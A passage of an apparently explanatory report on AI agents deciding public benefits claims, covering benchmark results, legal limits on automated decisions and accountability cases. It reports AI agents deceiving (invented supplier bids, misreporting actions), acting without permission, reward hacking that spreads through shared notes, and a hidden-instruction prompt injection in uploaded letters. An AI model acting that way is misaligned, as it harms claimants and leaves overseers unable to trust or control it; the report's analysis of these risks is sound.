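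Errors could also spread out so that no claim has more than one. That would hardly change the result, because 12 steps with a 1% error rate can cause errors in at most 12% of claims. It would matter more if the 99% accuracy figure were too high. A developer who tests each step separately with clean inputs will probably measure higher accuracy than the agent achieves on real claims, where wage records may be out of date and pay slips blurry. At 97% accuracy per step, almost a third of claims would contain an error.

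Some errors do no harm because a later step catches them. For example, the agent might compare the finished notice with the pay slips and find a wrong amount. This works only if the check doesn't repeat the reasoning that caused the mistake.

### When one model handles every claim

Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 claims involve a child who lives part of the week with each parent, and the agent misreads the rule on which household may count the child. It could get all 2,000 wrong. If one in ten human caseworkers misread the rule the same way, they would get about 200 wrong. Families in the same position would then receive conflicting decisions, which might alert someone to the mistake, but the agent's decisions would be consistent, so there would be no conflict to notice.

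If this were an agent's only flaw, its error rate would be 2%, far below the 17% of adverse SNAP decisions that states get wrong, so the agency might reasonably prefer the agent. But all its errors would affect the same kind of family, and the low overall error rate would make them easy to miss.

Using a second AI system to check the first may not help if both use the same model and misread the same rule. If the first system gets 5% of decisions wrong, a checker that misses a tenth of those errors leaves 0.5% of decisions wrong, but one that misreads the same rule could leave nearly all of the 5%.

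In Anthropic's Project Vend, a version of its Claude model runs small shops in the company's offices. The AI shopkeeper had been giving away too much, so Anthropic appointed a second AI agent as the shops' chief executive. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused and tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic notes that the two agents shared many blind spots, as one would expect from the same underlying model.

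### Customer-service tests

The tau-bench tests, from the AI company Sierra, are closer to a caseworker's job than most tests of AI agents. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), the second version gives the agent a written policy and tools for looking up and changing customers' records. In some tasks the agent must refuse a request that the policy forbids, and in others it must make the correct change. It passes only if the database ends up in the right state and the agent's messages to the customer meet the test's requirements.

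Leading models routinely pass more than 80% of the older tasks, which involve airlines, shops and mobile phones. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026) introduced a harder test in March, set at a bank with 698 policy and product documents. The average task draws on about 19 documents and takes 9.5 actions in the bank's software. The best model in March, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of the tasks. The best score has since doubled, with Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3% on the latest leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. An agent that fails nearly half of these tasks isn't ready to run a service unattended.

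An agency needs an agent that succeeds every time, so Sierra also reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task, averaged over all the tasks. If an agent's chance of success on a given task is p, its chance of succeeding on all k attempts is pᵏ.

GPT-5.5, which led an earlier round of Sierra's banking test, passed 37.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 20.6% on all four attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have passed about 2% (0.374⁴) on all four. So the model solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. The figures would fit a model that always solves a fifth of the tasks and solves each of the others about one time in five.

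That is partly good news for an agency. If it can identify the cases an AI agent handles reliably, it can assign those to the agent and the rest to caseworkers. The agent's decisions in the remaining cases depend on luck, so it might refuse a family today and approve them if they apply again tomorrow.

Even when Sierra gave the agents the right documents, the best score in March was only about 40%, so much of the difficulty was in applying the policy. Sierra also reports that weaker models searched the documents only once, even if the customer later said something new. Many models took the right actions and then added others that nobody had requested, such as filing a fraud dispute for a customer who only needed a new card. A benefits agent that made the same mistake might open a fraud case when someone reports a change of address.

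The scores also have flaws. *J-tau* (2026) identifies tasks in tau-bench that have no solution or no single right answer, and a scoring method that overestimates some models. An agent can also reach the right result in the wrong way, for example by processing a return before the customer has confirmed it. *CXBench* (2026) therefore scores the procedure separately from the outcome. In a benefits agency, an agent could correctly deny a claim without offering the interview the law requires.

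Knowing when to stop or ask is a separate skill, and early-2026 models were weak at it. In CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, which covers AI assistants in cars, Claude Opus 4.6 handled 80% of ordinary requests correctly three times in a row, but only 48% of impossible requests and 46% of ambiguous ones. Benefits claims are often ambiguous, and an agent that guesses will not refer them to a person.

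### Answering questions about SNAP

Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests general-purpose models on SNAP. The full set has 459 questions covering all 50 states and two territories, and the published scores use 230 of them. Each model talks to a simulated claimant and can search the web. A second model grades the conversation against a list of points that SNAP experts expect in a good answer, about six per question.

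On 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 76.9%. Claude Fable 5, which led when the test came out in June, scores 70.4% on the current version.

A score of 77% means that the model covered 77% of the expected points, not that 23% of people would get a wrong answer. A missing point may be anything from a minor omission to the fact that decides the claim. When Vals AI compared the grader with human experts on 124 points, they agreed on 81%, and in most of the disagreements the grader had failed a point that the experts would have passed. The true score is therefore probably a little higher.

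In the original study, the models averaged only about 55% on income and on household composition, both of which are central to the warehouse worker's claim. Letting them ask follow-up questions raised the average score from 28% to 53%, while web search alone raised it only to 33%. This fits the experience of Colorado's adjudicators, who spend much of their time working out what to ask.

Weaker models struggled at the same stages of the SNAP process as stronger ones. If an agency buys a second model from a different company to check the first, that check may therefore be less independent than the agency hoped. However, these scores don't show whether the models gave the same wrong answers.

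Opus 5 took about 30 minutes and cost $3.95 per question. Thirty minutes is too long for a phone call, but the cost would be modest for settling a difficult point in a case file.

The test was about giving advice, so it doesn't show whether a model could gather evidence and complete a case. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* comes closer, though it covers tax work. Agents work through 50 professional tax assignments using 1,789 files, and must spot issues the client may have overlooked, much as a caseworker has to find what an applicant left out. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, satisfies at least 95% of the grading criteria in 10.8% of attempts. That is a strict standard, and a partnership's tax return is harder than most SNAP claims.

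### Running a business for months

Agents once lost track of what they were doing in long tasks. Andon Labs, an AI testing company, designed Vending-Bench to measure this. In the test, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with suppliers, some of whom are hostile. Each model's score is its average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

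In a competitive version of the vending test in summer 2026, Claude Opus 5 finished with a record average balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it also invented bids from suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. It broke 11 agreements with its competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to Vending Times (2026). So the model could pursue a goal for a simulated year, but it treated some people badly in the process.

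Newer models don't always behave better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that still fixed prices but, unlike its predecessors, showed no deception that the testers could find. It also earned less. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called the next model a step back towards the earlier behaviour. An agency that updates to a more capable model could therefore find that it behaves worse.

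A benefits agency would not tell an AI agent to make money, as these agents were told to do, but it might tell one to reduce payment errors or close cases faster. A model that ignores refund complaints to keep more money might also ignore a claimant's letter to keep its error rate low.

Project Vend tested AI agents as shopkeepers with real customers. By its second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, it had shops in three cities and used models that are now old. One of the most effective changes was requiring the shopkeeper to check prices and delivery times before it gave a quote. It remained easy to fool, however. When an employee said that his whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, the shopkeeper believed him without evidence and ended up announcing that a member of staff had won the job. The employees were doing this for fun, and someone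 about to lose food assistance has a much stronger reason to keep trying.

### When more capable models behave worse

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The model was better than earlier ones at finishing hard tasks without help. But according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, it was less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside services even when that might be unsafe.

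Both faults would be serious in a benefits agency. An agent might record that it had contacted an employer when it hadn't, or suspend a payment when it only had authority to flag it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and stopping it from giving up too easily. A benefits agent faces this trade-off when an employer doesn't answer. It should keep looking for evidence, but only where it has permission to search.

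OpenAI caught the problem before release, but other developers' models have also misbehaved in tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud while acting as agents.

### How cheating spreads among agents

An agency would run many agents at once, and they would probably share case notes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when one such agent cheats. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid set programming problems that included one faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the fault.

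When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% when they could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw them in the team's records still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents learn a working method from the record and also take it as a kind of permission.

In teams that started with an empty record, agents had nobody to copy, but 33% still cheated in the first round. They had read in their instructions that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid removed that sentence, 4 out of 68 agents (6%) cheated.

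The equivalent in a benefits agency might be a check that treats a denial as correct whenever the file shows a missed interview. If an agent falsely recorded a missed interview to get rid of a difficult case, the check would accept the denial. Other agents could then find the example in the shared notes. Nobody has shown that this would happen, since Vaid tested only programming tasks and planted the first cheat himself in most of the experiments. But SNAP's payment error rate already rewards wrongful denials in a similar way.

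Vaid's results also suggest some remedies:

- **Warnings from other agents.** With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. Warnings were much weaker once the system had accepted the cheat.
- **A fresh start for each case.** Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record). When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%.
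- **The choice of model.** Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the task.

### Claimants will have agents too

AI also makes it easier to apply, complain and appeal. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) use "agentic flooding" to mean an AI-caused surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a public service. They found 84 likely cases in 11 countries, including nine cases in benefits and social protection. In most of the 84 cases, people used a language model to write the text and did the rest themselves. Agents that fill in forms on government websites on their own don't yet seem to play much part.

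The caseload at some German social courts, which hear benefits disputes, rose by 55% in 2025, and the courts largely blame AI-generated claims. Schmitz and colleagues report that some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. They included only surges that officials or credible outsiders had linked to AI, and didn't estimate how much of each surge AI caused.

A surge in applications may come from eligible people rather than from abuse. Long forms and obscure rules have always kept some eligible people from applying, and governments often budget on the assumption that many won't. Serving these people is the agency's job, but it may not have the money or staff to do it if AI helps more of them apply.

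The quickest response to a surge of machine-written claims is to make applying harder again, through fees, limits on applications or compulsory in-person appointments. These measures work, but they deter poor and vulnerable people most, and many countries prohibit fees for welfare applications. An agency could also use its own AI to process the extra claims. Governments introduced some AI tool in a quarter of the 84 cases. Such surges strengthen the case for giving AI agents more of the work.

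The claims may also be wrong. *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?* describes a small test by Propel, which makes an app for people on SNAP. Its staff asked ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork to fill in California and Florida applications for an invented woman. Both found the right website. But when they didn't have an answer, they usually guessed, and both confirmed on her behalf that she had read the legal statement. Her phone number had too many digits, and both used the first ten. Neither finished within an hour without help.

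If an AI agent guesses an applicant's income and gets it wrong, the error can count as her own false statement. If she is overpaid as a result, the state may demand the money back and ask whether she lied.

Poorly made software has flooded SNAP offices with applications before. In 2015 the tax software company Intuit began faxing SNAP applications for its customers without coordinating with the states. Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?* reports that some contained only symbols and that Intuit soon shut the service down. Propel proposes that agents prepare forms but never sign them, and that states be able to see which applications involved AI.

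### Forged documents and hidden instructions

AI has made documents easy to forge. In Brazil, people have used AI-generated medical certificates to claim disability benefits, and the government has responded by using AI to try to detect them. A picture of a pay slip is becoming weak evidence, so agencies will have to rely more on information directly from employers, banks and doctors. Using the same model everywhere makes this problem worse, because a forgery that gets past it once will probably get past it in thousands of other claims.

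A file can also contain instructions meant for the agency's AI. A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text, so it can mistake part of a document for an instruction. An uploaded letter might include a sentence telling the AI to treat the applicant's income as verified, in print too small or too pale for a person to notice. Developers train models to ignore such text, but a fraudster who tries many versions may find one that works.

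The agency can limit the damage by having one model only read the letter and fill in a fixed form with the employer, the dates and the amount. That model can't approve or pay anything, so a hidden instruction in the letter couldn't make it issue a payment, though it could still make it enter a false amount. Other software compares the form with wage records before the claim goes further.

### What better models would fix

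Some of these limits are already disappearing. In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, Guarino asked whether someone with $10,000 in savings could get SNAP. Earlier models said probably not. Several 2025 models correctly answered that it depends on the state (most have no limit on savings). Models will probably also get better at reading poor scans, following long policies and filling in awkward forms. The score on Sierra's banking test doubled within months, so an agency shouldn't base a ten-year plan on what agents get wrong today.

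More capable models may not behave better. Claude Opus 5 earned the most in the vending simulation but also broke the most agreements, and OpenAI withheld a model that was more capable than its predecessors. But Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rules throughout Vaid's experiments. A model's behavior seems to depend heavily on how its developer trains it, so an agency can't rely on greater capability alone.

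AI agents are also limited by a lack of access to information that agencies hold. In one of Vals AI's sample conversations, a claimant in Missouri asked how long her remaining SNAP money would stay on her card. Federal rules let each state choose between two methods, and the model couldn't find out which one Missouri uses, partly because the state keeps its policy memos behind a password. It told her this and advised her to plan for the stricter method. A more capable model couldn't have read the memos either, but Missouri could give them to its own agent. The best score rose by more than six points between June and October without any such access, so Vals AI goes too far in concluding that the bottleneck is data and not the models' ability.

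Old software causes similar trouble. In Propel's test, Claude couldn't operate a drop-down menu on Florida's website, and its attempt to get around the problem froze the page. A better agent might manage the menu, but a direct connection to the state's system would make the menu unnecessary. A direct connection isn't enough for agents that send payments. If it fails halfway and the old system can't confirm whether the money went out, even a perfect agent must risk either paying twice or not paying at all.

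Some questions remain unsettled, such as how much access to SNAP a state should give up for fewer payment errors. An AI agent could estimate how many eligible families a stricter proof requirement would turn away, but it could not determine how many the state should accept.

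## Which decisions the law reserves for officials

Even an AI agent accurate enough to decide benefits claims may lack the legal power to do so. In the United States, the limits come mostly from rules about who employs the decision-maker, which Congress wrote to keep political patronage out of benefits offices. The European Union regulates automated decisions directly.

### Why US benefits decisions need civil servants

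The Social Security Act of 1935 helped states pay for unemployment insurance but let them hire whomever they liked to run it. Only four states required civil service hiring for this work. Ho and colleagues report that payments ran weeks late as a result, and that a senator complained in 1937 that states were giving responsible jobs to incompetent clerks. Congress changed the Act in 1939 to require merit staff, whom states must select for ability and protect from partisan pressure.

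A Labor Department notice in the Federal Register (2001) gives another reason. An employer's unemployment tax depends partly on how much the state pays its former workers, so an adjudicator who decides a claim also affects that tax and has to be impartial between the worker and the employer.

Nobody can threaten to fire software, as a party boss could threaten to fire a clerk in 1937, but politicians can still pressure the people who set its rules, and those people may work for a private company.

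Merit staffing covers only some of an agency's jobs, and the Labor Department identifies them by asking whether the work is "inherently governmental", meaning so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must perform it. The term comes from Circular A-76, a White House policy on what federal agencies may contract out to companies. Under the 2003 version, inherently governmental functions require substantial discretion and include actions that significantly affect a person's life, liberty or property. The definition normally excludes collecting information for an official or advising one.

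The test is hard to apply to routine claims. Comparing the warehouse worker's wages with a fixed limit involves little discretion, but the result significantly affects her. Ho and colleagues quote one commentator who thought defining the term was harder than nailing Jell-O to a wall.

The policy has also long treated programming as ordinary commercial work, so a state may hire a company to write the software that applies its eligibility rules, but not to decide unemployment claims. If Bovens and Zouridis are right that automation moves discretion to the software's designers, US law reserves the caseworker's decision for officials but lets contractors exercise much of the discretion.

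### Two Labor Department documents that conflict

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 12-01, Change 2* (2021) reserves four activities for merit staff:

- advising a claimant about eligibility, or an employer about tax, on the basis of their own circumstances
- analysing facts in order to decide eligibility or tax liability
- making that decision
- directly supervising people who do any of these things

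The letter also bars automated systems from making findings of overpayment or fraud, as the department had told Michigan in 2015. A contractor may record that a claimant missed a deadline, but a civil servant has to make any denial that follows.

The U.S. Department of Labor's handbook for grading states' decisions, an older document revised in 2012, is more permissive. It notes that some states use software to decide limited questions, such as whether a claimant was available for work, from her answers alone. The handbook allows this if the facts "lead to only one conclusion"; otherwise an adjudicator must intervene. The software must also confirm her answer, let her change it and warn her that the answer could affect her benefits.

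Suppose a claimant reports that she spent the whole week in hospital and could not have taken a job. Her state's law requires her to be available for work, with no exception for illness. Software confirms her answer and denies that week's benefit. The handbook would allow this, but the 2021 letter reserves the decision for a merit employee. The department lists both documents as continuing, with no expiry date.

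A state's lawyer could try to reconcile them by arguing that the letter restricts who may replace a civil servant but not the agency's own software. The letter is mainly about when states may use contractors, and its separate ban on automated fraud findings would be unnecessary if it had already banned every automated decision. But the letter gives states flexibility over automated data processing only when the processing doesn't affect eligibility decisions, which suggests a broader restriction.

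Ho and colleagues read the letter as ruling out most automation, including chatbots that give personal advice. They think it could even rule out tools that analyse a case for an adjudicator. That reading seems too strict for Colorado's question-drafting tool, since the letter says that advising officials is not normally an inherently governmental function.

Wisconsin's model is harder to defend. Congress had relaxed merit staffing until 14 March 2021 so that states could temporarily hire staff and take other steps to process claims quickly. Wisconsin could have relied on this when it released holds in bulk in December 2020, although Congress probably had human staff in mind. It kept using the model after the exemption ended. If no civil servant considered the individual holds, those later releases fit neither document well, because a prediction with a confidence score of 0.8 is not a case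 where the facts lead to only one conclusion.

### SNAP and Medicaid

SNAP had no merit staffing rule until 1977. The current federal regulation, *Program administration and personnel requirements* (eCFR), requires state employees hired on merit to conduct certification interviews. Volunteers and other outsiders may not conduct these interviews or certify applicants, which means formally approving them for benefits, with exceptions for a few groups such as disaster victims.

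This rule is narrower than the one for unemployment insurance because it covers only certification. The federal study of SNAP bots read it as requiring a merit worker to make the final decision in every case, but Ho and colleagues point out that the regulation doesn't use the words "final decision".

Some SNAP cases already continue without a worker reviewing them. Households must file periodic reports between renewals. The Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program -- Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) describes bots in Illinois and New Mexico that process these reports on their own if nothing has changed. If something has changed, the bot creates a task for a merit worker. States only have to notify the federal government of bots like these.

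A state needs federal approval before it uses AI. It also needs approval for other advanced software that flags cases for extra review, as the tools in Michigan and Nevada do. The state must explain how the technology will affect access to SNAP and the duties of merit staff. It must also show how it will monitor accuracy and, if someone appeals, audit what the software did in their case.

Under eCFR's *Single State agency*, a Medicaid agency may delegate eligibility decisions only to another government agency with staff employed under a merit system, such as a state health insurance marketplace. Only the Medicaid agency's own officials may issue its policies and rules. CMS stated in 2013 that determining Medicaid eligibility is inherently governmental.

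None of this requires a person to look at each case, so states can let software decide applications and renewals. Using software still meets the programme's requirement for government decision-makers because the decision legally belongs to the agency that runs it. The rule covers only eligibility, so it doesn't stop private companies from deciding which treatments to pay for.

### The May 2026 invitation to states

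The Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP): Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) invites states to apply for demonstration projects in which people who are not merit staff certify SNAP applicants. It follows the Office of Personnel Management's *Certifying the Use of a Merit Personnel System* (2025), which reversed a 2024 policy that limited staffing in many federally funded programmes to state and local government employees. States may now choose how to staff a programme unless another law requires a particular method. SNAP has such a law, and the Food and Nutrition Service is still reviewing how it fits with the 2025 change.

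The North Carolina Department of Health and Human Services' *Merit Based Requirements for Eligibility Determination Functions for FNS SNAP* (2025) tells counties that a person hired on merit in one county may be able to do SNAP eligibility work in another through a contract agency. Counties must keep these workers out of Medicaid eligibility decisions.

The May memo is about personnel and never mentions AI. It doesn't authorise AI to certify anyone or remove the separate requirement for approval of AI tools. A state would need to ask specifically for permission to have software certify applicants without a person. If the plan conflicted with the SNAP statute, the state would have to run it as a demonstration project, with a robust evaluation and no extra cost to the federal government.

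The memo could still indirectly affect the use of AI. If a contractor's employee may certify applicants, one company could supply both the software that recommends a decision and the person who approves it. That person would lack civil service protection and might have a quota. A successful test would also weaken the claim that only civil servants can be trusted with certification, which is the main legal obstacle to automating it. Earlier, more cautious Food and Nutrition Service exemptions let community organisations interview applicants in small projects, and applicants could choose to see a merit worker instead.

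### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Ending a benefit has such effects.

There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and includes suitable safeguards. A benefits agency will usually need authorisation in law, because someone who depends on a benefit can't freely refuse consent. If the decision uses health data, the agency must also either obtain explicit consent or show a substantial public interest based in law.

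An agency can't avoid Article 22 by adding a person who approves everything. In guidance revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which one organisation calculated a score and another made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it had made no decision itself, because the lender had refused the loan.

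The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. The referring court had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. If only the refusal had counted as the decision, the woman would have had no reliable way to learn how her score was calculated, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it and the lender generally wouldn't know.

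A benefits agency that buys fraud scores from a company is in a similar position to the lender. The judgment was about contracts, so applying it to public benefits would extend it, but the court's concern about a gap in protection applies equally to them. It is harder to say how much reliance is too much. A high rate of agreement with the system doesn't show whether officials rely on it too much, so the agency would need records of what they looked at.

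### What the EU's AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the systems themselves. It classes an AI system as high-risk if a public authority uses it to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, including health care, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. High-risk systems are legal, but they must meet many requirements.

The developer must manage risks, use suitable data, document the system, build in logging and make human oversight possible. The design must let overseers override the system's output and must account for automation bias. The agency must then assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. As a public body, the agency must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses the system, and tell people when it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them.

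The EU AI Act does not require an official to decide every case. An agency could comply with it and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR if no national law authorises its automated decisions.

A tool is exempt from the high-risk class if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting incoming documents, and does not profile people. A larger gap comes from the Act's definition of AI, which excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's averaging and Tennessee's if-then rules would therefore probably fall outside the Act, although both did great harm. Article 22 covers automated processing of any kind, including rule-based software.

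The requirements for high-risk benefits systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, Article 22 and national law mainly determine which decisions officials must make.

### Germany's conditions for automatic decisions

Since 2017, Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed authorities to fully automate administrative acts, which are binding official decisions in individual cases. A legal provision must permit automation for that kind of decision, and the law must leave the authority neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. For example, if a law allows it, an authority may automatically charge a fee set by a fixed table, but it may not automate the decision on whether to waive that fee out of fairness.

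Most German social benefits come under a parallel but looser provision, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code. It allows a fully automated decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The agency must also consider relevant facts that the person provides and the automated process would miss. For example, if a claimant adds a note that her hours have just been cut, software that reads only the numbers on her form would have to pass the note to someone.

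These provisions make the legislature or the agency sort out which decisions can be automated before automating them. They work best for decisions that only require arithmetic, and worst for claims that look simple but are complicated by an attached letter. A language model could read the letter, but section 35a would still rule out automating the decision if it required discretion, however well the model exercised it.

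### Australia after Robodebt

Australia's social security law already allowed automated decisions before Robodebt. It lets the head of the responsible department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which then legally count as the department head's own. This couldn't make Robodebt's income averaging lawful, because a computer's decision has to meet the same legal test as a person's.

The position is less clear under Australian statutes that lack such a provision. In *Pintarich*, a 2018 tax case, a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter about a tax debt. Two of three Federal Court judges ruled against the taxpayer, holding that the letter was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one.

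In 2023 the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek review, agencies would explain in plain language when they use automation, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The Attorney-General's Department opened a consultation on such a framework in November 2024. The framework still appears to be at the design stage.

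A narrower duty takes effect on 10 December 2026 under changes to the Privacy Act. Federal agencies and many companies will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs and what kinds of personal information the programs use. The duty also covers decisions made by a person if a program does something "substantially and directly related" to making the decision. It does not give anyone a right to have a person decide.

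### Ending someone's coverage in one minute

Suppose an AI system recommends ending the warehouse worker's health coverage, and an official reads and confirms the recommendation a minute later. None of these laws sets a minimum review time, so such a quick review is not unlawful in itself.

In the United States, a court applying Medicaid's staffing rule would ask who employs the official. The rule is satisfied if she works for the Medicaid agency, however little she read, but not if she works for a contractor that makes the decision itself. Whether the mother received proper notice and the chance of a hearing is a separate constitutional question. In an unemployment benefits case, the agency would have a further problem, because the 2021 letter also reserves the analysis of the facts for merit staff, and an official who only reads the AI's conclusion has arguably left that analysis to the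 software.

A European court would look at what the official could do in the minute and what she did, including whether she had the pay slips, whether she could have said no, and whether she had ever done so. If her confirmation was a formality, the decision was solely automated, and the agency would need a law that authorised it and protected the mother. From December 2027, a regulator could also ask whether the agency had trained the official and given her the support she needed to disagree. A recommendation to revoke health coverage is a central example of what the AI Act treats as high-risk, so the agency would struggle to argue that the system was only preparatory.

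In Germany, if the official really took part in the decision, it is an ordinary one that she made with a computer's help. If she didn't, a court would probably treat it as fully automated and ask whether anything in the file called for an official's attention. The mother's changing hours, or a son who may qualify even if she doesn't, would be good reasons to find that something did.

Australia has no state-run equivalent of Medicaid's income test for basic health coverage, but the same thing could happen with a cash benefit. A court would examine whether the evidence met the test in the statute. The official's haste might matter little under social security law, which allows a computer to make the decision. If the statute didn't provide for computer decisions, the mother could cite *Pintarich* and argue that nobody had made a decision.

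## Who answers when an automated decision is wrong

Suppose the official's one-minute confirmation was lawful but the recommendation was wrong, and the mother loses her coverage. She needs someone to explain why, restore the coverage, compensate her for the harm in the meantime and fix whatever caused the mistake. These are separate duties, and an agency can perform one and neglect the others.

| Duty | Assistive tool | Automated decision | Full delegation | When nobody answers |
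|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | The caseworker who decided | The agency, often with the supplier's help | The agency, using reasons the AI generates | Nobody at the agency understands the calculation |
| Correct | The caseworker or a hearing officer | A hearing officer, if the person appeals | The AI, unless the law guarantees a human hearing | The person doesn't know there was a mistake |
| Compensate | The agency, usually by restoring the benefit | The agency, usually by restoring the benefit | The agency, usually by restoring the benefit | The person has already gone without care or lost a home |
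| Change the system | Managers and the supplier | Managers and the supplier | The officials who set the AI's goals | Officials fix single cases and never look for the cause |

### Arkansas and the duty to explain

Arkansas pays carers to help disabled and elderly people with tasks such as dressing and bathing, so that they can live at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In January 2016 the state gave that decision to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs). An assessor still visited and asked questions, but software ran about 60 of the answers through a kind of flowchart to put each person in a category. The state had set the number of hours for each category. The programme served about 8,000 people, according to the Associated Press (2018). Almost half had their help cut, a federal appeals court noted in a later case, *Elder v. Gillespie* (8th Cir.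 2022).

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had her home care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. Neither she nor the assessor seemed to understand why. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who took up the cases, said nurses told people that the computer had done it.

The algorithm was a set of written rules that filled about 20 printed pages, so an expert could have checked it. But someone could lose dozens of hours of care a month because of a score of three instead of four on a single question, and one assessor had recorded that an amputee had no foot problems. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that even rules written by people can interact in more ways than anyone can follow.

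The mistakes came out only in court. De Liban asked the algorithm's designer to work out one plaintiff's category by hand, and after a break the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020) reports that the company that installed the software had not properly accounted for diabetes or cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people. The designer later estimated that about 19% of people lost out because diabetes was omitted. He did not consider the omission an error, and thought the choice of whether to use a version that counted diabetes was a close call.

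In November 2016 a federal judge ordered the state to explain each cut in plain terms, with specific references to the method and the person's health. The state rewrote its notices and kept using the algorithm. In a second lawsuit, in state court, the plaintiffs said they had lost 43% of their hours on average, and the state's highest court upheld a temporary order protecting them, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). In May 2018 the trial judge barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly, because its public notice had not described the nature and significance of the change, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. Both rulings concerned disclosure, so neither judge had to decide whether the algorithm measured people's needs correctly.

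Idaho officials could not explain the formula behind cuts to disabled people's care budgets. Around 2011, some of these budgets fell by as much as 42%, and the state called the formula a trade secret. Eppink (2023), a lawyer for the people affected, told a US Senate committee that each official he questioned named a colleague who could supposedly explain the cuts, until he was referred back to someone he had already questioned. He had to hire three experts to make sense of the formula.

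### Checking an AI's reasons against the rules

A language model can always produce an explanation, but the reason it gives may not be the one it used. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) points out that this is also a legal problem, because US courts must set aside a federal agency's action if it is arbitrary.

One way around the problem is to check whether the stated reason would justify the decision in law, whatever went on inside the model. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built such a check for CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. A language model first translates the state's eligibility rules into formal logic, for example:

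if gross income > limit for the household's size, then not eligible.

The model then translates the agency's explanation into the same form, and the researchers add the facts of the case. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together, looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, it lists the rules involved.

In one case, San Diego County ended a man's benefits because his monthly income of $2,678.41 ($728.11 in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits) was over the $2,082 limit. The solver found no contradiction. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the same explanation, the solver found a contradiction and identified the income rule.

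Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla did this with 50 real hearing decisions, testing each as it was and with the outcome reversed. The system judged about 98% correctly. It was weaker at identifying which rule the explanation conflicted with, scoring from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship on a scale where 1 means it listed every relevant rule and no others.

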